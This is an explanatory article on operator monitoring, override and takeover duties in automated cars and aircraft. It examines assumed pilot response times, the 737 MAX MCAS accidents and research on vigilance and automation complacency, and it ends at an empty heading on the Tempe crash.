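# Operator intervention in autonomous systems: how standards should specify override, takeover and monitoring duties

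## What is an operator of an autonomous system expected to do?

Operator intervention is any act by which a person changes what an automated system is doing, such as braking a self-driving car that is going too fast, disconnecting an autopilot or halting a chemical process. Many systems that people call autonomous depend on a person, the operator, to watch the automation, overrule it when it acts wrongly and take the task back when it fails. The operator may be a pilot, a driver, a supervisor at a remote desk or a member of a control-room crew. Standards and safety regulations specify what the operator must do and, sometimes, how quickly.

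An operator of an autonomous system is expected to supervise it and step in when needed, rather than control it from moment to moment. On a motorway, a driver without cruise control sets the car's speed continuously, easing off as the car ahead slows. Adaptive cruise control works the throttle and brake to hold a chosen speed and keep a gap to the car in front, while the driver watches and steps in if the gap shrinks. Engineers call this second arrangement supervisory control. In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah describe the change as a move from commanding the automation "in-the-loop" to supervising it "on-the-loop".

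An operator can supervise one task while performing another. With cruise control on, the driver supervises the speed but still steers continuously, so it makes more sense to ask who controls each task than who controls the car.

### Monitoring, override and takeover

An operator has three duties, which standards often combine under a single word such as "supervise". Monitoring means following the automation and its surroundings closely enough to notice when something goes wrong, as when a driver using adaptive cruise control checks in a bend that it is still keeping its distance from the car ahead. Override means that operators overrule or stop the automation on their own initiative, as when the driver brakes because the gap is closing. Takeover means assuming the task itself, with or without a request from the system, as when the cruise control shuts down and the driver has to manage the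 speed for the rest of the trip.

Override and takeover are different actions, but one press of the brake can be both, which is partly why people confuse them. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the six levels of driving automation, describes a parking feature that a person runs from outside the car by holding down a button on the key fob. If a dog walks into the path, the person can let go of the button to stop the car, which overrides the system without taking over the parking. A driver who resumes driving in response to a system's request has taken over without overriding anything.

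The duties also place different requirements on a design. Monitoring requires attention through long stretches in which nothing happens. Override requires a working control within reach, and takeover requires enough skill and understanding of the situation to do the task by hand. A driver whose brake pedal has failed cannot use it to override the system, however watchful they are. A 2026 guide from the standards body ASTM addresses this kind of mismatch in aviation with an analysis of whether each agent's authority is in proportion to its responsibilities.

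Monitoring also differs from what SAE International calls receptivity, the ability to reliably turn one's attention to a stimulus when it occurs. A person can hear a fire alarm without having monitored it. A driver using cruise control must monitor both the road and the feature rather than wait for an alert. In more automated cars, the person may only need to be receptive, which is a much lighter duty and leaves them free to do something else.

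The vocabulary is also inconsistent outside road vehicles. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found requirements for human-robot teamwork scattered with no common framework, so they gathered 361 of them from 14 standards, reports and papers. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, the resulting paper, has separate categories for monitoring performance, allocating control during operation and a human's built-in authority to override.

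### Two ways an intervention begins

Sometimes the operator has to detect the problem. Sherry and Bashatah give the example of a Tesla running its Full Self-Driving feature on a ramp where two lanes became one. The car did not merge and headed for the vehicle on its right. In a case like this, an operator who is not monitoring will not intervene.

In the other kind of case, the automation reaches its limits and hands the task back to the operator. One example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. Its airspeed sensors froze intermittently and gave conflicting readings, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft at night, in a storm, while streams of error messages arrived. The automation had detected a problem, but the crew still had to work out what it was.

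Systems give operators very different amounts of notice before a handover. When a sensor fails, a simple driver-support feature may disengage just as it shows a malfunction message, so the driver must resume driving immediately. A more capable system issues a takeover request (SAE International calls it a "request to intervene") and, under SAE's specification, keeps driving for at least several seconds afterwards. The phrase "the system will alert the operator" describes both designs without specifying how much time the operator gets.

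If a tyre bursts while such a system is driving, the user feels the car pull to one side and, under SAE's definitions, is expected to respond whether or not a request appears. The user is not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror, since this does not affect how the system drives.

### From trigger to hazard

Whichever way an intervention begins, it either succeeds in time or it does not. The clock starts at the triggering condition, the point at which things begin to go wrong. Someone or something must then detect the problem, the operator must decide what to do and act, and the machine must respond. Together these steps make up the time required:

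time required = detection + decision + action + machine response

An intervention works if the operator can complete it before the hazardous event, such as a collision. Sherry and Bashatah call the time required "time on procedure" and the time available before the event the "available operational time window". Both start at the same trigger.

Some invented but ordinary figures show how this works. The cruise control loses track of a slower car in a bend, 60 metres ahead, and the driver's car closes on it at 10 metres per second. If nobody does anything they collide in 6 seconds, which is the time available. Suppose the driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice, half a second to decide and half a second to reach the brake. Braking at 5 metres per second squared then removes the difference in speed in 2 seconds. The time required is 4.5 seconds, and the driver succeeds with 1.5 seconds in hand. (The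 comparison is slightly strict, because the gap closes more slowly once braking starts.)

If the driver is instead looking at a passenger and notices the danger only after 5 seconds, the time required rises to 8 seconds and the foot reaches the brake at about the moment of impact. Only the detection time has changed; the car, the brakes and the driver's reflexes are the same. A reaction time measured in someone already watching for trouble is therefore a poor guide to the whole interval.

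Takeover time, which studies of automated driving often report, covers only part of the period between a problem arising and the car completing its response. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines it as the time from the start of the takeover request to a "significant intentional intervention by the human driver", usually on the pedals, the steering wheel or a switch that turns the automation off. It excludes any delay before the system makes its request and anything the car still has to do after the driver's first input. If a system needs 2 seconds to recognise that it is in difficulty, those seconds reduce the time available but are not counted in the takeover time.

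The time an operator takes to respond and the window available for a response both vary, even for the same operator following the same procedure, because circumstances differ. Safety depends on how often a slow response coincides with a short window, so an average response time that fits within the window is weak evidence of safety.

### Four categories for pilots, six levels for drivers

How much of this work falls to the operator depends on the kind of automation. In September 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set out four categories. Its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) applies them to tasks rather than whole aircraft, because the FAA considers a term like "autonomous aircraft" too broad to yield suitable requirements. One aircraft can have tasks in several categories, and its pilot has to manage the combination.

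SAE's driving levels sort features by a similar division of labour. At Level 1 a feature controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, while the driver watches the road and supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within set conditions, but needs a fallback user who must be able to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no fallback user, because it can bring itself to a minimal risk condition, such as a controlled stop at the roadside. A Level 5 system does the same but is not limited to set conditions.

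The FAA lists the SAE scale among its references but gives no conversion between that scale and its own, so the last column of this table is only a rough match.

| FAA category | What the automation does | What the pilot must do | Nearest SAE level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Helps with the task | Perform the task, with help | 1 |
| Supervised | Performs the task, under watch | Monitor, correct undesired behaviour or take over | 2 |
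| Alternative | Performs the task unwatched, though perhaps not in all conditions | Perform the task in the conditions the automation cannot handle | 3 and 4 |
| Autonomous | Performs the task in all possible conditions | Nothing; the pilot has no means of performing the task | 5, in a vehicle without driver's controls |

The definition of the supervised category includes all three duties of monitoring, override and takeover. It also requires the designer to ensure that the automation enables the pilot to perform the task. In the autonomous category, no intervention is possible, so the automation alone must identify and carry out the right behaviour in every operating condition.

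Because the FAA classifies automation by task, the cruise control counts as supervised automation for keeping speed but as assistive automation for driving. The alternative category matches the SAE levels less well, since it includes both a Level 3 user, who has to respond within seconds, and a Level 4 passenger, who never has to respond. That is the most important difference on the SAE scale for writing a takeover requirement, and the FAA's category name does not indicate it. A requirement for alternative automation would also have to specify how the pilot learns that the automation is nearing its limits and how long it will continue to operate.

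The four categories are also not successive stages. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported before publication that the framework does not assume progress towards full autonomy, whereas the European regulator's roadmap for artificial intelligence assumes steadily increasing automation.

Both schemes describe the role that a design gives to a person. According to SAE International, a driver who fails to monitor the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver. A level therefore describes what the manufacturer expects people to do and is not evidence that they do it.

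### How a requirement binds a design

SAE's taxonomy is voluntary, and the FAA's framework supplies terms and principles for later approvals, so neither requires anyone to build anything. Requirements become binding through a longer process, which is easiest to follow in the certification of airliners.

US airworthiness rules, most recently revised in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), require system failures to be rarer the more severe their effects. In a safety assessment, the manufacturer then lists the ways in which functions can fail, works out how each failure would affect the aircraft, its occupants and its crew, and rates the severity on a five-step scale. That rating determines how reliable the equipment must be.

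The manufacturer also needs a means of compliance, which is a test, analysis or demonstration that the regulator accepts as proof. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one for this requirement. A manufacturer may propose another, though the FAA advises getting early agreement on the choice. The regulator grants approval once it accepts the evidence. For a complete aircraft design, that approval is a type certificate.

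The upper three severity ratings carry these limits, as average probabilities per flight hour:

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too burdened to be reliable | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

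### The operator inside the severity rating

The rating of a fault depends on assumptions about how people will respond. Suppose the cruise control is being certified on the airliner scale, and a fault could make the car speed up towards the vehicle ahead. If the assessors assume that the driver brakes in time, the fault causes a fright and some extra work, and "major" seems a fair rating. If they assume that the driver does not, it causes a fatal crash and is rated "catastrophic". The "major" rating allows the fault to occur 10,000 times as often. It also removes the fault from the rule that no single failure may lead to a catastrophic outcome, so a design with one sensor might pass where a "catastrophic" rating would require two.

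*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, traces a "major" rating on the Boeing 737 MAX to an assumption that pilots would respond in time. After that rating, the aircraft became the subject of two fatal accident investigations.

Such an assumption can require the operator to be very reliable. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours, the limit for a major failure, and kills people only when the operator fails to stop it. To keep fatal events within the catastrophic limit of one in a billion hours, the operator may fail no more than once in 10,000 faults.

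Manufacturers do not have to demonstrate such a figure. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to put probabilities on crew errors. It asks manufacturers to verify that the system gives the necessary indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to complete the action successfully and in time. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists make that judgement, with simulator or flight tests in complex situations. If the indication is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may treat the action as satisfactorily completed, which sets the operator's failure rate to zero in the arithmetic above.

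Some credit for the crew is reasonable, because pilots do deal with failures and conditions that no designer foresaw. The FAA counts this resilience among the things that automation could erode. But the credit rests largely on expert judgement, while the equipment whose failures it offsets has to meet a numerical limit. The 2024 guidance makes assumptions about the crew somewhat clearer. On instructions from Congress, it puts more emphasis on manufacturers documenting failure modes and the associated pilot response times.

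## Why may response times assumed for pilots not fit people who supervise automation?

US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance gives pilots up to 3 seconds to react when an autopilot malfunctions. That figure may not fit people who supervise automation, because it excludes the time taken to notice the fault and is based on someone watching closely all the time. A supervisor of reliable automation may need much longer to notice a fault, and more time still to identify it. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an international review of how the FAA had certified the aircraft, questioned the response times, which remain in FAA guidance.

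### What the guidance assumes

*14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, the US rule on autopilots, requires that a malfunction not create hazardous loads or hazardous deviations from the flight path, assuming the pilot starts to correct it "within a reasonable period of time". The rule does not give that period as a number. The FAA gives numbers in an advisory circular, which sets out a means of complying with the rule. The current circular for autopilots is *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014).

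In a failure test under this circular, the test team inserts a fault, and the pilot recognises its effects, waits for a set reaction time, and then recovers the aircraft. A test pilot could respond almost at once, so the delay represents the slower response of a pilot on an ordinary flight.

Recognition time depends on the type of fault. In a "hardover", the control suddenly moves to full displacement and the pilot feels the aircraft move. The FAA expects recognition to take at least 1 second, and a manufacturer that assumes less has to justify it. In a "slowover", the control drifts gradually and the pilot has to spot the deviation on the instruments. There is no standard recognition time for slowovers. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on what counts as recognition, such as a certain deviation on the approach display. In cruise, a slow sideways drift may go unnoticed for a significant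 time unless the aircraft has an alert for excessive bank.

The reaction time starts at the moment of recognition and depends on the phase of flight. The values have hardly changed since the Federal Aviation Agency's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1965), an early circular from the body that became today's FAA:

| Phase of flight | Delay after recognition, 1965 | Delay after recognition, 2014 |
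|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise and descent | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Manoeuvring, such as turns | 1 second | 1 second |
| Instrument approach | 1 second | 1 second |
| Last part of the approach or landing | None | None |

Sherry and Bashatah list the 2014 values as recognition times, but in the circular they are reaction times. The difference matters because a supervisor is most likely to be slow at noticing the fault. The guidance sets a minimum of 1 second for recognizing a hardover, but no maximum.

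The FAA also publishes a general flight test guide for airliners, AC 25-7D, which refers readers to the autopilot circular. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, test pilots following the two documents often allow 1 second for recognition and 3 seconds for reaction, or 4 seconds in all.

A few extra seconds can make a large difference, because a deviation may grow much faster than the delay. If a fault makes an aircraft accelerate downwards at 1 metre per second squared (an invented figure), the height lost is half the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time. The aircraft therefore drops 8 metres if recovery begins after 4 seconds and 72 metres, nine times as far, if it begins after 12. The assumed delay also affects operating limits. For autopilots without built-in protection against failures, the lowest height at which a crew may leave the autopilot on during some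 approaches is typically at least twice the height lost in the failure test.

### Where the three seconds came from

Sherry and Bashatah trace the three-second figure to a circular of July 1968, AC 25.1329-1A, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review also cites, but the figure is older. In the 1965 circular, the Federal Aviation Agency described a three-second delay as a value it had accepted on past certification programmes. It justified the figure by this precedent and an argument about how crews worked, and cited no experiment.

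On those earlier programmes, the three seconds were counted from the aircraft's first response to the fault, as measured by an accelerometer or another instrument. The agency pointed out that pilots in normal service have no such instrument. They learn of a malfunction when the aircraft leaves its path, the controls move abnormally or a reliable warning goes off. The 1965 circular therefore counted from the pilot's recognition of the malfunction, which made the allowance more generous.

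The agency then argued that the delays were reasonable because operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and its autopilot at all times. The pilot in the 1965 circular was therefore already supervising an autopilot, which complicates Sherry and Bashatah's account that the standards date from a time when operators were still "in-the-loop". The outdated assumption may instead be that this supervision never lapses.

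The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1B* (2006) replaced the 1968 circular but kept its three-second figure. In the 2014 version, the FAA still treats reaction time as dependent on how attentive the pilot is in each phase of flight. On an approach, it assumes that the pilot is "carefully monitoring" the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for studies that supported the recognition and reaction times and found none.

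Other airworthiness rules limit what a design may require of a pilot without specifying a response time. Sherry and Bashatah describe the typical wording, which requires that an aircraft be operable with normal pilot skills, without "exceptional piloting skill, strength or alertness". This still implies a response time, because if a fault leaves 2 seconds to act, somebody has to judge whether acting that quickly takes exceptional alertness.

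It is difficult to judge what counts as exceptional alertness when people supervise automation. The alertness that is ordinary for a pilot flying an approach by hand might be exceptional five hours into a cruise on autopilot. Some rules also omit alertness. The rule on stability augmentation systems, as the NTSB quotes it, mentions only skill and strength.

### A pilot who is watching and knows what is coming

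Sherry and Bashatah object to the assumed times for two reasons. Autopilots have become more reliable and cockpit alerts have improved, so it may no longer be appropriate to assume that pilots watch the automation as closely as they once did. A test pilot also knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond, whereas an airline pilot on a routine flight expects none. Sherry and Bashatah credit these points to a personal communication from Immanuel Barshi, a human factors researcher. Their wording also closely follows the findings of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, so the two sources do not support the argument independently.

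The contrast with test pilots is slightly overstated. Under the 1965 circular, the pilot in an approach test was allowed to know the purpose of the flight but not when the fault would occur. The deliberate 3-second wait also partly allows for what the pilot knows in advance. But it does not reproduce the work of diagnosis, because the test pilot still knows what has failed when the wait ends and can make the right correction at the first attempt. An airline pilot might spend those seconds wondering whether the fault is in the aircraft or in the instrument.

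The most relevant measurements come from a NASA study of qualified, current and active airline pilots, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), by Casner, Geven and Williams. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the pilots took substantially longer to recognise and react to abnormal events than the FAA guidance assumes, even when they expected the event. Sherry and Bashatah use the study's times for recovery from stalls and from windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction.

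The result for expected events is the hardest to reconcile with the guidance, because pilots missed the assumed times even when they knew what was coming. Surprise therefore cannot be the whole problem. The comparison with the FAA's figures is loose, though, because a stall or windshear is a different problem from an autopilot hardover. These recoveries also don't show how long a pilot takes to notice a slow drift during a quiet cruise.

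The review also cites several FAA studies in which general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. General aviation covers most flying outside the airlines and the military. Its pilots often have less training than airline crews, so these times do not transfer directly, but they show that real responses can take much longer than 4 seconds.

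Automation can also hide signs of a problem from the pilot. The FAA gives the example of an aircraft that loses thrust on one side while the automation is flying. The autopilot may compensate by rolling the aircraft slightly, which leaves little for the pilot to notice. Even a pilot with fast reflexes may therefore not realise straight away that anything has happened.

### The 737 MAX as a test of the argument

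The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. Boeing's remedy included software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. In its original form, MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and either angle-of-attack sensor gave a high reading. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again 5 seconds later if the reading stayed high.

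For its safety assessment, Boeing had to decide how a crew would respond if MCAS acted when it should not. The NTSB lists four assumptions that Boeing used for flight controls on all its models:

- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded input and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional piloting skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to reduce increased control forces, for example by re-trimming.
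- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised for the failure.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The assumption of immediate action came from AC 25-7C, the flight test guide then in force, where it helped explain why certain control forces last only a short time. In its assessment, Boeing used this testing convention to predict how airline crews would behave.

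The MCAS design also used the four-second allowance. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would travel a little over 1 degree in the four seconds before the pilot responded. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the assumption was that a pilot could overcome this movement without difficulty. Boeing relied on such assumptions when it rated unintended MCAS operation as "major".

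Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in an engineering simulator, where it made the stabiliser move as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier forces on the control column and saw the nose go down. Boeing did not simulate the faults that might set MCAS off, because it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement, whatever the cause. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor would have produced several other warnings at the same time, and the pilots received none of them.

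Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. During take-off, the captain's stick shaker began vibrating the control column to warn of a stall. The airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it up, and about 5 seconds later MCAS began trimming it down again. The crew extended the flaps and retracted them almost 2 minutes later. MCAS then acted more than 20 times in 6 minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few inputs, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

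A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several MCAS inputs, the captain found that he could stop the problem with two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. He switched the motor back on, saw the problem return, and switched the motor off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

The FAA had warned pilots before the second accident. In November 2018, it ordered a flight manual revision that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the switches at cutout for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after lift-off, and the crew faced a stick shaker, conflicting instrument readings and a general caution alert. MCAS trimmed the nose down for 9 seconds. About 3 seconds after it stopped, the captain partly reversed the movement.

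The crew discussed the cutout switches after a second MCAS input and, based on the flight data, apparently used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the motor was on again. MCAS acted once more and the nose dropped. All 157 people on board died.

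The captain's first trim input came about 12 seconds after MCAS began to act, three times the assumed 4 seconds. By then the stabiliser had been moving for 9 seconds, or about 2.4 degrees at MCAS's rate, rather than 1 degree. The trim record does not show when the captain first realised that something was wrong. The slow first response explains only part of what happened. The Lion Air crew repeatedly countered MCAS without disconnecting it. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS stopped when a pilot trimmed, then started again.

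The accidents therefore provide strong evidence for half of Sherry and Bashatah's argument, that the assessment conditions made the fault too easy to identify. The evaluating pilots had one clear symptom, while the accident crews had several competing ones. The accidents provide little evidence for the other half, that pilots relax when automation is reliable. MCAS worked only while the crews were flying by hand, and a decision during certification had removed its description from the draft crew operating manual, so the Lion Air crews can hardly have been expected to monitor it.

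Working from preliminary accident reports, the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect the pilots' response. In two of its seven recommendations, it said the FAA should have Boeing, for the MAX, and the manufacturers of all other US-certified airliners reconsider any assumption that pilots will act immediately and correctly. The manufacturers should take into account every alert that might accompany the fault, then change designs, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB also recommended that the FAA notify foreign regulators of the problem.

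In two more recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilot response and to build them into its regulations and guidance. In the last two, it called for design standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots which action matters most, and then for a requirement to install them. The NTSB did not propose a better response time to assume. It noted that in 2002, long before the MAX, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found that no method existed for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular design.

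### What changed after the accidents

In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to demonstrate, before the FAA issues a new or amended type certificate for an airliner, that they have accounted for "realistic assumptions" about the time pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions (49 U.S.C. 44743(b), *Pilot training requirements*). Those assumptions must rest on test data, analysis or another technical method of validation, and must take account of generally accepted scientific consensus among human factors experts. The provision covers passenger airliners with 30 or more seats and cargo versions of them. Because it includes amended certificates, it would apply to a derivative such as the MAX.

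The law does not specify a response time, and it is not clear that experts agree on one. In February 2021, the FAA was only starting to review the literature on how quickly pilots respond to alerts, according to a presentation by its chief adviser on flight deck human factors (Abbott, 2021, *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities*).

The condition also takes effect only on the day after the FAA issues certain regulations under the 2020 act. The act first called for an expert review of the assumptions about pilot response, and then for whatever regulations the head of the FAA considered necessary to carry out the review's recommendations. If the FAA decided that none were necessary, the condition would never take effect. In January 2026, the code still tied the condition to those regulations without giving a date. It is unclear whether the FAA has issued any of them, so manufacturers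 may not yet have to meet the condition.

The General Aviation Manufacturers Association, a trade body, has conceded much of the critics' case on response times. It had human factors specialists from aircraft and avionics companies review 12 documents on the MAX. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) presents the group's 15 recommendations. One is for industry to develop a method of demonstrating realistic response times that cover both recognition and reaction, with representative pilots, realistic operating conditions and the effect of surprise. Manufacturers could continue to use standard values, but they should validate them.

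GAMA also points out that the three-second figure appears in a binding rule as well as in guidance. The rule requires manufacturers to evaluate how an airliner handles after its trim system has run for three seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had recommended that the FAA reconsider this figure, especially for automatic trim systems that depend on the pilot to notice and stop a runaway.

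The association's next two publications carry out other recommendations from the 2023 report. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes a qualitative method in which a team works through a crew's tasks, identifies possible errors, and rates how serious each would be with and without safeguards. The method is partly a response to the limits of testing, since a rare error may never occur in a test, and a test designed to provoke one can alert the pilot to what is coming.

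GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) describes airline pilots as generally the test subjects closest to the people who will eventually fly the aircraft. A representative sample should also reflect differences in experience, training, language and culture, which can be expensive to arrange. According to GAMA, no other detailed guidance exists on how to choose such a sample.

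All three publications are voluntary, and neither of the later two provides the method for demonstrating response times that GAMA asked for in 2023. The FAA's 2024 guidance on safety assessment emphasizes documenting response times more, but the delays have not changed. The FAA lists its autopilot circular, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), as active.

### The case for fixed values

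Defenders of the current guidance can reply that it already allows recognition time to vary. The FAA's autopilot circular bases recognition time on the fault, the phase of flight and the crew's duties. The minimum is one second for a hardover, and slower faults need criteria agreed with the FAA.

Fixed delays also make tests repeatable. If test pilots responded at their own pace, the height lost after a fault would depend partly on who was flying. With a fixed delay, engineers can compare two autopilots, or the same autopilot before and after a change, and attribute any difference to the equipment.

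This is a good reason to use a fixed delay in a flight test, but it does not show that 3 seconds is right or that designers should assume the same delay. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to treat the figures as evidence that an airline pilot would respond correctly within 4 seconds. It also doubted that they were following the spirit of the guidance on variable recognition times, because only a time below 1 second needs formal justification. A manufacturer may therefore not have to justify assuming 1 second for a fault that takes 20 seconds to notice.

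The review proposes that manufacturers provide validated recognition and reaction times for each failure, taking account of everything else happening in the cockpit. Test pilots would begin recovery only after that combined time had passed. The tests would remain repeatable because the delay would still be fixed within each one, but it would be based on evidence about the particular failure. Sherry and Bashatah would go further and measure how often operators finish too late.

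## How well do people monitor automation that rarely fails?

People monitor automation poorly when it rarely fails, especially if they have something else to do at the same time. Evidence for this comes from laboratory experiments, studies of drivers, and a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, involving a self-driving test car with a person behind the wheel to supervise it. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents provide little evidence on this question.

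Three separate problems can weaken an operator's monitoring. Vigilance falls over time, so people miss more signals the longer they watch. Automation complacency is poorer monitoring than the task requires, usually when the automation is reliable and the operator has other tasks to attend to. An operator who is out of the control loop can lose situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next.

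Drivers using cruise control can fail to monitor it in three ways. One who has watched an empty motorway for an hour may be slow to notice brake lights. Another may read messages because the cruise control has never failed. A third may look at the slower car ahead without realising that the cruise control is no longer detecting it. An instruction to keep looking at the road addresses the message reading, but not the faded attention or the misunderstanding.

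### Vigilance falls even without distractions

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment that imitated the work of wartime radar operators, who waited for rare blips on a screen. Participants watched a pointer step round a blank clock face and had to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the two-hour session went on, and most of the increase came within the first half-hour. Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter (2018) point out in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* that this happened even though the participants had instructions and the motivation to do well.

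Mackworth's participants had no competing task and no automation to trust, so neither distraction nor misplaced trust can explain the decline. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary on later research, makes the stronger claim that perfect vigilance is impossible even in theory. A standard need not settle that question. The clock test is duller than most real monitoring, so the size of the decline may not carry over, but a design that requires hours of unbroken attention depends on something people have not been able to sustain.

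Lisanne Bainbridge applied this finding to industrial control rooms in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate a process because people make mistakes, then rely on people to catch the automation's mistakes, a monitoring task that people do badly. Bainbridge also pointed out that operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill they need to take it over.

### Complacency appears when other tasks compete

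In the best-known experiments on complacency, people monitored automation while doing other tasks. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults performed three tasks at once in a simplified flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at a set level, and supervised automation that monitored four gauges. Gauges drifted out of range 16 times in every 10-minute block, and the automation corrected most of these faults. When it missed one, the participant had 10 seconds to notice and press a key.

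For some participants, the automation caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the rest, it alternated between those two levels. After the fourth block, participants with alternating automation detected more than 80% of the faults it missed. Detection stayed low among those with constant automation, although both groups had done well when they monitored the gauges by hand. The experimenters shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The group with constant automation then improved, but still detected fewer faults than the other group.

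People whose automation always caught 14 faults monitored it about as well as people whose automation always caught 9. The automation's consistency seems to have mattered more than how many faults it caught. But even the better automation missed two faults every 10 minutes, which no airline would accept, so the experiment cannot show how people behave with automation that fails once a year.

In a 1993 paper, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation of constant and variable reliability and found that the gap in failure detection became substantial after about 20 minutes. People who had only the gauges to monitor detected failures very efficiently under both conditions. This result is the main reason to distinguish complacency from declining vigilance. Mackworth's participants got worse even though they had no other task, whereas constant reliability impaired detection only when people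 also had other tasks.

The two problems can also occur together. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made their test more realistic by having the automation fail only once in a session. People who had other tasks were more likely to miss the failure when it came late in the session than early.

Drivers show a similar pattern. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants, 19 of them on real roads and 22 in simulators. All compared manual driving with automation that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the automation was on. Their mental workload did not change significantly, so the automation may not have made driving feel much easier.

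Habits of inattention can also take weeks to form. Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 drivers for a month and filmed them. When using a system that both steered and controlled speed, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. A simulator session of an hour or two may therefore understate the problem. The sample was small, though, and signs of disengagement, such as a glance at a phone, don't necessarily mean that a driver has missed a hazard.

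### Looking without understanding

Operators can fail to act even when they are watching the hazard. On a test track, Victor and colleagues (2018) gave drivers a supervised automated car that performed very reliably until an obstacle appeared that it would not avoid. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 28% of them crashed into the obstacle while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

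The drivers had lost track of which hazards were theirs to handle, which is different from falling vigilance or from complacency in the sense of looking elsewhere. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying trade-off, which the human factors researcher Mica Endsley calls the "automation conundrum". More reliable automation makes people less aware of what it is doing, and therefore less able to step in.

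The amount of work the automation does also matters. Eighteen experiments between them compared lower and higher degrees of automation, in fields such as aviation and process control. Pooling the results gives rank correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the degree of automation and several outcomes:

| Outcome | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
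| Performance when people must resume the task after a failure | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

The drawbacks seem most likely once automation moves from analysing information to choosing actions. In a car, that is roughly the difference between a display that warns of a shrinking gap and a system that decides when to brake. The individual experiments produced conflicting findings, and the result for situation awareness is only just statistically significant.

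Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not in degree. If they are right, the table can't be used to calculate how much worse a control-room crew will do after a failure. It is still a reason to test the crew both in normal running and after a failure, since more automation can improve performance in one condition while harming it in the other.

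Side tasks worsen the loss of situation awareness under automation. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers doing a side task had less situation awareness under automation than in manual driving, even with adaptive cruise control.

### The Tempe crash

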